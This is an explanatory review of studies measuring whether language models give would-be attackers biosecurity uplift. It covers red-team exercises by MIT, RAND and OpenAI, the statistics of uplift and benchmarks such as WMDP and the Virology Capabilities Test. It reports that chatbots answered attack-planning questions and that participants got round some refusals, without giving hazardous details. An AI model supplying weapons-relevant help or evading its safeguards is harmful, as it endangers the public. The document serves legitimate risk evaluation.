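# Evidence that language models can supply biosecurity-relevant information, and what it shows about their capabilities

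## What the studies measure and the terms they use

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Those collections include scientific papers and discussion forums, so the models can answer many questions about biology. Since 2023, researchers, AI developers and governments have tested whether some of those answers could help someone who wants to cause harm, and whether they would help more than an internet search.

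The tests concern biosecurity, a term that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses mainly for preventing people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. The paper reserves "biosafety" for accidents in legitimate research. Biosecurity-relevant information is knowledge that could help or hinder the deliberate misuse of biology. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, an account of how an infection spreads helps a health ministry plan its response but could also help an attacker.

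### Repeating, combining and correcting

A model can inform a person in several ways, and a search engine matches some of them better than others. In baking, for example, a model can repeat an oven temperature that any cookbook contains. It can also combine facts from several sources into advice for someone with an old oven, an unusual flour and a kitchen high in the mountains. If the loaf comes out flat, the model can identify the mistake from the person's description of what happened.

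A model adds little by repeating a public fact that a search would have found. It is more serious if the model helps combine such facts. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) are concerned that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They measure help with making a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one, since a model could be good at one task and poor at the other.

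Correction matters because people who do not know what they got wrong do not know what to search for. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, noted that language models, unlike search engines, can bring up factors that the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink considered it an open question whether the models of 2023 taught such subjects better than a search engine.

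### From a correct answer to harm

A correct answer can lead to an attack only if several other conditions are met. Someone must intend harm and have usable knowledge, meaning knowledge that is correct, complete enough to act on, and understood. That person also needs practical laboratory skills, materials and equipment. Finally, the attempt must not be stopped by a supplier, a colleague, the police or anyone else. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar sequence as a "biorisk chain" that runs from an intention to a release, and places access to information near its beginning.

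How much better information raises the share of would-be attackers who succeed depends on the later conditions. Suppose that one in a hundred people with the necessary knowledge would also meet all the other conditions. If a model raises the share of would-be attackers who have that knowledge from 20% to 40%, the share who succeed rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. If they all lack the skill, the share stays at zero however good the model's answers are. Real conditions are less independent than in this example. Sandbrink pointed out that more people might try a laboratory feat if AI assistants make it look more achievable, so better information could also affect how many people form the intention.

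Most studies test only usable knowledge. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected access to information through language models with the later steps. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that public studies with human participants had still mostly dealt with planning on paper and retrieving information. Their own trial took place in a physical laboratory but did not include acquiring materials.

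Legal and safety concerns explain much of this gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, researchers who study AI assistance with real weapons development risk breaking national security law or international treaties, and publishing the results could spread harmful knowledge. Researchers therefore often use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require skills similar to those needed for dangerous tasks. Many tests involve no human user. They consist of a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models, and often an expert baseline, the score of trained specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. A benchmark score shows what a model can answer but doesn't measure what a person could do with the answers.

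### Wider access and a higher limit

Sandbrink, then at the University of Oxford, gave an influential early account of how AI might change biological risk. It distinguishes language models from biological design tools, a term that Sandbrink introduced. Language models learn from text and mainly affect who can do things that are already possible. Biological design tools learn from biological data, help to design proteins or other biological agents, and mainly affect what is possible at all.

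The argument compares four situations, assuming no safeguards in any of them. With neither language models nor design tools, only a few actors can cause large-scale harm with biology. Language models alone would give more people access to existing capabilities. Design tools alone would raise the limit of what a sophisticated group could do, without adding many new groups. With both, more people could reach that higher limit.

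Sandbrink offered the scheme as a way of sorting possibilities, called the risks "still largely speculative", and asked for studies that carefully compare language models with the internet. Sandbrink also expected the line between the two classes to blur, because language models might become a convenient way to operate design tools, and design tools might themselves lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory checks. The first change has begun. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for a user who types requests in plain language, though there is little research on how much this helps a novice. Studies of people using chatbots therefore bear mainly on access and provide little evidence about whether the limit has risen.

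### Tacit knowledge

The argument about access assumes that a lack of knowledge stops people from making biological weapons, and that a text can supply that knowledge. Scholars of past weapons programmes have long doubted the second assumption. Their central concept is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

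One classification divides tacit knowledge into three categories. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, because people are unable or unwilling to do it or because it is impractical. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready, and can be learned only through practice. "Collective" tacit knowledge develops when specialists from different disciplines work together.

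Long before chatbots, Jefferson and colleagues disputed the claim that new techniques were "de-skilling" biology and would soon make it accessible to anyone. Part of their evidence comes from an international competition in which student teams engineer biological systems. Although the teams had considerable guidance from senior scientists, the students with biological training still tended to do the central laboratory work. One participant had planned to do mathematical modelling and learn some laboratory work, but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because the project left too little time to learn the basics.

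In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) also concluded from past state programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, that gathering the relevant information and expertise was not enough to guarantee success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how the Soviet Union tried to move production of a weapon from the institute that had designed it to a plant elsewhere. The plant received extensive written protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the whole transfer took five.

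Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the lesson to AI. A novice cannot tell whether a model's instructions contain a critical error. Even flawless instructions do not confer laboratory skill, and users have to adapt them to local equipment and conditions. To stay secret, covert programmes also tend to organise their work in ways that hinder learning. Some have halted work, moved equipment and possibly destroyed documents because of the threat of an inspection.

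This record is good evidence that documents alone are not enough, even for a state with trained staff. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a model can answer questions and a written protocol cannot. Some of what the visiting scientists brought to the Soviet plant may have been weak tacit knowledge, which a capable model might now supply. Sandbrink expected AI laboratory assistants to lower the barriers posed by weak and collective tacit knowledge but to leave somatic skill largely untouched. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and challenge the importance of tacit knowledge altogether. This dispute also affects how people interpret laboratory trials.

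The disagreement is largely about how much of the missing knowledge people can put into words, and written tests are poorly suited to settling it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Some questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and others are meant to have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. A high score is evidence of rare knowledge. But a question with a written answer can only cover knowledge that somebody has written down, so the test covers weak tacit knowledge but not manual skill.

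### Uplift, and three ways to express it

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually internet search. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way. Measuring uplift requires a control group of participants who work without a language model. A study without a control group can show that a model gave people useful information, but it can't show uplift, because they might have found the same information on the web.

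Many of these studies recruit novices, people with little or no training in the biology being tested, but each study sets its own limit on prior experience. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject and excluded people who had finished a degree in the field. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Tasks differ even more than participants, and Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift figures across written benchmarks, computer analyses and laboratory work.

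When each participant either succeeds or fails, researchers can express uplift in three ways. Let *p₁* be the success rate in the group with a model and *p₀* the success rate in the control group, both written as fractions:

Risk ratio = *p₁* ÷ *p₀*

Odds ratio = [*p₁* ÷ (1 − *p₁*)] ÷ [*p₀* ÷ (1 − *p₀*)]

Gain in percentage points = 100 × (*p₁* − *p₀*)

In statistics, "risk" means the probability of any event, even a desirable one. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so one success for every nine failures gives odds of 1 to 9.

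In a hypothetical study with 100 people in each group, 10 succeed with a model and 5 succeed without one. The success rates are 10% and 5%, a gain of 5 percentage points. The risk ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2. The odds of success are 10 ÷ 90, or about 0.111, with the model and 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.053, without it, so the odds ratio is about 2.1.

Here the two ratios are nearly equal, but the gap between them grows quickly as success becomes more common. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) gives two pairs of rates, each with a risk ratio of 2. The table lists them alongside the invented study.

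| Success with a model | Success in the control group | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 | 2.0 | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 5% | 2 | 2.1 | 5 points |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 11 | 45 points |

A reader who mistakes the odds ratio of 11 for a risk ratio will think the model made success eleven times as likely, when it only doubled the success rate. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns that this error is common in published work and is most misleading when more than about a fifth of people have the outcome. Risk ratios are also hard to interpret without the control group's success rate, which limits how large they can be. If 66% of the control group succeed, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.5, even if everyone in the other group succeeds. An easy task therefore cannot produce a large risk ratio. When a task is very hard and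 almost nobody in the control group succeeds, a handful of successes in the other group can produce a large one.

### Confidence intervals, power and results that are not significant

In the invented study, the difference between ten successes and five could easily be due to chance. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 5.6 for the study's risk ratio. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.4 to 2.8.

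If researchers ran very many valid studies and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016).

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its P value is 0.05 or less. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect and every other assumption were correct. When a result is significant, the 95% interval for the risk ratio usually excludes 1, the value for no effect. The interval in the invented study includes 1, so its result is not significant, even though twice as many people succeeded with the model as without it.

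Statistical power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. Suppose a model truly raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. A study with 100 people in each group would have only about a one-in-four chance of giving a significant result. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take more than 400 people in each group. In a real trial, Hong and colleagues enrolled 153 people, but far fewer completed the work than planned, leaving the trial with about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 on its main measure.

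A non-significant result therefore does not show that a model has no effect, and neither do several such results together. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a P value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but combining them with a standard method gives an overall P value of 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence against "no effect".

Showing that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, requires a different kind of analysis. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends several methods, including the equivalence test. Researchers decide the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out effects of that size. The invented study would fail this test for almost any sensible threshold, because its interval is compatible with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that makes them five times as likely to succeed.

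## 2023 and 2024: first demonstrations and first comparisons with internet search

The earliest public studies tested models from 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced. The studies' results don't apply to current models, but the debates they started about control groups, small samples and refusals continue.

### A classroom exercise at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an early demonstration in "Safeguarding the Future", a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four non-scientist students and instructors each had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. Each group used a single computer to question GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and other chatbots, some of them openly available. Participants could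 also use search engines on their own devices, and there was no control group.

Within the hour, the chatbots had identified potential pandemic threats, pointed to relevant scientific papers and answered questions about several stages of a hypothetical attack. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have made many of the same suggestions, although the chatbots had missed a requirement that made one option much harder. One group met no refusals, and the other two got round occasional ones. The researchers therefore concluded that the usual safety training of the time, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour, was inadequate.

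At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had found and how much effort the answers had taken. The paper is based on those reports and describes the exercise as "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Nobody repeated the same questions to see how much the answers varied, and the only replication was the use of three separate groups. The participants were novices, but they had already heard experts lecture on biological risk, so they may have known better than most people what to ask.

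The exercise shows that the chatbots of early 2023 would discuss the subject and could gather relevant facts for people without scientific training. It cannot show whether they helped more than a search engine would have, because there was no comparison group working without chatbots.

Soice and colleagues expected language models to make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to causing a pandemic, but attributed this more to gaps in public knowledge about dangerous viruses than to weaknesses in the models. The exercise did not test that explanation. It also provides no evidence on whether someone with the right information could have used it, because no participant attempted laboratory work.

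The paper also explains that the researchers published because they found the results worrying enough that others should know of the weakness and fix it. They judged the risk of disclosure tolerable because the viruses discussed were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one on purpose. That is a sensible reason to publish, but it also means they were worried about agents that scientists might identify in future, not the ones the chatbots had named.

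They proposed that outside specialists test new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and that companies that make synthetic DNA screen every order. Their preliminary estimate was that removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They wrote that the importance of screening DNA orders had been well known since 2006, so the case for it did not depend on the exercise.

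### Reception in the press and in Washington

News coverage often claimed more than the paper did. The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* described the classroom task fairly accurately, but its headline was wrong, because nobody had created a virus. It also did not mention that the exercise lacked a comparison with internet search. Science|Business was more careful and reported that the chatbots' instructions were incomplete.

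Larger outlets also covered the paper. MIT News summarised a report in *Science* as a warning from Kevin Esvelt, the paper's senior author, that AI could help a malicious person with no science background design and order a pandemic virus. MIT News also described a Vox article on the findings of Esvelt and his students.

The exercise became part of a debate in Washington that was already about donors' influence as well as evidence. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order, since rescinded, that required developers of the most advanced models to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons. Two months later, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described a conflict between researchers who feared AI catastrophes and others who thought that wealthy donors had pushed those fears up the agenda. An anonymous biosecurity researcher complained that policymakers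 had skipped the research into whether there was a risk at all.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most concrete criticism. A study that the article does not name had suggested that language models could greatly speed up the development of bioweapons, and Raji dismissed its findings as "stuff that you can literally Google and find online". Alexander Berger heads Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the criticized work. Berger replied in general terms that data about catastrophes are always limited because the catastrophes have not happened yet, and that this does not make concern about them unfounded.

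### The missing comparison

One reading of Raji's objection is that the facts were already public, so a model that repeats them does no harm. This reading is too strong, because a model might also combine scattered facts or correct a user's mistakes.

The other meaning is that nobody had checked whether the same people could have found the same things without a chatbot. This criticism is much harder to answer. If all three MIT groups could have produced equally good reports using only a search engine, the chatbots' answers would have looked just as alarming, but the uplift would have been zero. Peppin and colleagues later called the internet comparison a "critical baseline" that the exercise lacked.

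Some later demonstrations also lacked a comparison with internet search. A 2023 follow-up by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues raised similar concerns about openly released models. Esvelt later shared worrying chatbot conversations with *The New York Times*, as Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Such conversations are evidence of what a model will tell a determined specialist, but by themselves they cannot show how much the model's answers would improve anyone's performance.

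The exercise by Soice and colleagues had no control group, so it is weak evidence for or against the danger they described. But it raised a question that other researchers could test properly, and the two studies that did so both cited it.

### RAND's red-team study

The first of the two came from RAND, an American public policy research organisation. In a preliminary report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) had found that models could generate troubling text, but they left the practical effect to future research. In the final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), they tried to measure that effect with a red-team exercise, in which specialists play attackers to find weaknesses.

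Mouton and colleagues had twelve teams of three researchers each write a plan for a biological attack. The four fictional scenarios had attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model called "A", and one had the internet and a model called "B". Their report does not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. They assigned the teams at random and gave them seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours of work per person.

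Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, then judged the plans. They gave each plan scores from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility, discussed their disagreements and submitted final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the two into a single "viability" score:

Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula is a geometric mean, so it penalises a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other. Scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, compared with 3.0 for scores of 3 and 3. On the scale, 1 to 3 meant "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory".

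| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the four teams without one, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.64). Teams using model A scored 0.12 points higher than teams without a model (P = 0.87), and teams using model B scored 0.56 points lower (P = 0.25). Mouton and colleagues also compared the two components separately. Teams with models did somewhat worse on biology and somewhat better on operations, but neither difference was significant. No team in either group produced a satisfactory plan.

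Twelve teams is a very small sample. Mouton and colleagues wrote that the study could have detected a difference of about 1 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have required a sample ten times as large. A true gain of 1 point would have produced a significant result only about half the time. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The data count against a large average gain but are compatible with a moderate one.

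Differences between teams made a small effect even harder to detect. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two had little experience with biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models but not with biology, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. The chat logs and discussions with the team suggested that its success came from careful reading of the scientific literature, so its score may not be evidence that skilled users could get dangerous help from a model.

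The high score should also count for less because that team started and finished later than the others, only four specialists judged its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than access to a model. Walsh (2024) reached the same conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

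Alarming answers and user satisfaction are not reliable signs of uplift. The logs contained troubling answers like those that had alarmed the MIT group, but Mouton and colleagues judged that these generally matched information already online, and the teams that received them did not write better plans on average. One team using model B felt that it had obtained the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the original twelve.

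Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models of the time, but also that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The more cautious statement fits the data better, because either of two problems they acknowledged could have hidden a real effect. Participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and the design may have prevented anyone from writing a viable plan.

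They also thought that biological attacks might be very hard to plan. This is consistent with a database they cited, which lists only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, or roughly 0.02%. The median death toll of those 36 was zero. Nearly all of them took place before chatbots existed, so the data are better evidence about the rarity of such attacks than about language models.

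### OpenAI's study of experts and students

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. The company recruited 50 experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4.

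Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, which together covered the stages of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different process and agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a real weapon. Specialists from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

The graders scored answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether they included the key steps), completeness (whether they included the details needed to carry out those steps) and innovation. OpenAI also measured how long each task took and asked participants how difficult it had been.

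Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. The differences in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was significant under OpenAI's main analysis. On two of the tasks, students with the model matched the accuracy of experts who had only the internet. The model did not make participants noticeably faster, and innovation scores were low in every group.

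Some of the gain in completeness may reflect how much participants wrote down. Language models produce long, detailed answers, whereas people using a search engine do not always write down everything they find. A grader could then give the longer answer a higher score even if both participants had found the same facts. OpenAI raised this possibility but could not test it with its data.

The accuracy score had a different weakness. A participant who missed an early step received no points for later steps in the same part of the task. OpenAI reasoned that an early failure would prevent later success. But Walsh pointed out that someone who made a single early mistake could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. A model might help these two people to very different degrees, because correcting one mistake would be enough to help the better-informed person.

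OpenAI summarized its findings as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* repeated Gizmodo's suggestion that the company wanted to calm policymakers. OpenAI did have an interest in a reassuring result, but it also published the numbers that its critics later used.

### The dispute over significance

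Whether OpenAI's result is statistically significant depends on the choice of test. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find an apparently significant difference by chance. If a model has no effect, 20 independent tests have about a 64% chance of producing at least one P value of 0.05 or less. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result would need a P value of 0.0025 or less.

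OpenAI compared people with and without the model on every measure, for each task, among both experts and students. If all 50 of those comparisons are counted, the corrected significance threshold would be 0.001. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure and had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

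Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the footnote contained the real result. He wrote that the correction makes sense when researchers search through many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis, but that this study had an obvious question from the start, which was whether a model makes people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI had applied the correction anyway and so, probably by accident, underreported a result that deserved concern.

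This is a strong objection, because accuracy was the natural main measure. But OpenAI presented it as one of five measures and did not report having chosen a single main test in advance. Analysts who pick the most important measure after seeing the results are more likely to mistake a chance result for a real effect. The follow-up Marcus proposed would settle the matter by using more experts and a single test registered before the study begins.

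Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each of five tasks, and among experts, the group with GPT-4 did better on all five. Marcus compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the five results are not independent. If the random assignment happened to put slightly better experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task.

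Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is a risk ratio of 4 and a gain of 12 percentage points, based on a difference of three people. If the model had no effect and five of the 50 experts were going to succeed anyway, at least four of the five would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about one time in six.

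Marcus was right that samples of this size could not show that GPT-4 made no difference. With 25 people in each group and no correction for multiple comparisons, a one-sided test like OpenAI's has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). With a significance threshold of 0.001, the difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

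The estimated gain for experts was 0.88 points whichever statistical test was used. OpenAI wrote that it was unclear how large a gain in access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer might change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain. It also warned that the usual statistical methods aim mainly to avoid false alarms, whereas a missed danger could do far more harm here.

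### What the refusals hid

Refusals affected both studies. In the RAND study, Model A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users often went back to search engines. Model B answered more readily, but its useful answers came in small pieces that users had to check. The RAND results therefore describe two products with their safeguards in place, and are less informative about the best performance the models were capable of.

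OpenAI removed most of this obstacle for its experts by giving them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. Its students used the standard version and spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards. An automated search found a refusal or a technical error in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'.

This makes the larger gain among experts hard to interpret. They may have gained more because they ask better questions and notice mistakes, but they also had a more helpful model, and the study's design cannot separate the two explanations. The students were also older than typical undergraduates, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI described them as more educated and experienced than it had expected.

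A study of ordinary chatbots shows what the public can get from a product today. A study of unrestricted ones is a better guide to what might happen if safeguards fail or if someone releases a similar model without them. Neither study tested an openly available model of this kind, and OpenAI also switched off web browsing and data analysis, tools that could have made GPT-4 more useful.

Walsh observed that companies that pay for tests of their own products will face suspicion about their motives, but outside researchers may be unable to obtain unrestricted models, such as unreleased or modified versions. Funding does not reliably predict the result, however. RAND reported no significant effect, even though it had received more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, which was worried about AI risks, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

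OpenAI suggested several reasons why its findings looked slightly more worrying than RAND's. Its experts used a model that did not refuse, it had more participants, it tested individuals for a few hours while RAND tested teams for weeks, and the scoring was different. Given these differences and the wide uncertainty, the two studies do not really contradict each other. A model could help people slightly with set questions without visibly helping them write a complete plan.

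### How thin the evidence was

By the end of 2024, few public studies had asked people to use language models for tasks of this kind. The review by Peppin and colleagues lists four: the MIT exercise, the RAND study, the OpenAI study and an internal test of Claude 3 by the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not publish the number of participants, their expertise or enough detail to judge whether the result was significant.

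These few studies were less independent than they appear. Peppin and colleagues pointed out that Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four. Gryphon supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges for RAND's study. Shared staff could carry similar assumptions about which tasks matter from one study to the next, though this does not make the results wrong. Their review also found that AI safety researchers and established specialists in biological risk seldom cited each other's work.

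Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with internet access alone. They cited a similar judgement from January 2024 by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an official advisory body. The commission reasoned that language models provided no information beyond what was already online.

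Both conclusions are stronger than the studies support. Information can exist online without people being able to find and use it, and two small studies without a significant result cannot establish that an effect is absent or unimportant. The caption of the review's summary table is also slightly misleading. It attributes a "non-significant increase in risk" to every study with an internet comparison, although RAND's average difference was a decrease and the significance of Anthropic's result was unknown.

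Peppin and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise the evidence itself, which they described as at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. They recommended studies with clearer controls and more realistic conditions that would cover the whole path from information to harm. They also warned against reading their findings as a dismissal of the risk, and described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

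The final version by Peppin and colleagues, published in June 2025, kept this assessment but added a discussion of newer models. By then, OpenAI had reported that its deep research system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. None of the controlled studies in the review had tested either system.

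## From 2024: biology question sets and scores above experts

A study with human participants takes months to plan and run, so its results often describe models that developers have already replaced. A benchmark is much faster to run once specialists have written the questions and agreed on the answers. Testers can give it to each new model as it comes out and compare the score with those of older models.

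By mid-2025, public benchmarks were the most common tests of biological risk in developers' reports on their newest models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers for the research group Epoch AI and found that the most common benchmarks were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

### WMDP and the problem of publishing dangerous questions

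*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing dangerous questions with correct answers would itself help attackers, so the researchers wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one part of it. A model's score is therefore an indirect estimate of its dangerous knowledge.

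Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first version had 4,157 questions in all, and Ho and Berg later reported that the biology part had 1,273. Each question has four options, so a program can mark the answers.

Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any question that seemed sensitive, and removed those questions immediately. Two more specialists then checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls.

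This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. If WMDP is a good proxy, a model's score on the public questions should resemble its score on the private ones. Li and colleagues tested this on two openly available models, before and after unlearning, a technique meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. The public and private scores were similar each time.

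This evidence is useful but narrow. It comes from two models, and with only 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by up to about nine percentage points in either direction. It also compares two multiple-choice tests, so it cannot show that either predicts how much a model would help a person.

Li and colleagues concluded that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They drew weaker conclusions from high scores, because a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable sequence of steps.

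### LAB-Bench and ordinary biology

The research organisation FutureHouse released the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, or LAB-Bench, in 2024 to measure how useful models are to working biologists. The benchmark covered finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, looking things up in databases, correcting faulty laboratory protocols and several kinds of molecular biology, according to the paper on a successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). These are everyday research skills, and FutureHouse did not choose them for their relevance to weapons.

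Developers nevertheless used parts of LAB-Bench as evidence about biological risk, especially the questions on protocols. Each of these questions presents a protocol with an error deliberately added and describes the bad result that would follow. The model has to identify the error. Ho and Berg doubted that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct public protocol.

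For the successor, Laurent and colleagues hired experts who had, or were working towards, doctorates in biology or related subjects. The experts wrote most of the questions about scientific literature so that only one source would contain the answer, and other specialists reviewed the questions over several rounds. These steps make the marking more reliable, but they also give every question a single agreed answer, which real research problems often lack.

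### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. The test covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include an image, as a researcher might when asking a colleague for advice. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions need images.

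SecureBio left explicitly hazardous material out of the VCT but chose methods that could be dual-use. The Beam report therefore treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two benchmarks. Its writers aimed for practically important questions that nobody could answer with a web search. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, though only the "weak" kind that people can write down.

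To obtain an expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from their own areas of specialisation and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%.

SecureBio has since built more benchmarks, several of which its *2025 in Review* describes as non-public. Secrecy keeps sensitive questions away from readers and the answers out of future models' training data, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions are sensible or the answers correct.

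### How a score of 22% can be informative

The VCT's format makes it harder than it looks, so a score of 22% is not as poor as it would be on a school examination. Each question presents several statements about a problem, and SecureBio gives credit only if the person or model picks out all of the true ones.

Consider a question with five statements. Each can be true or false, so the number of possible answers is

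2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

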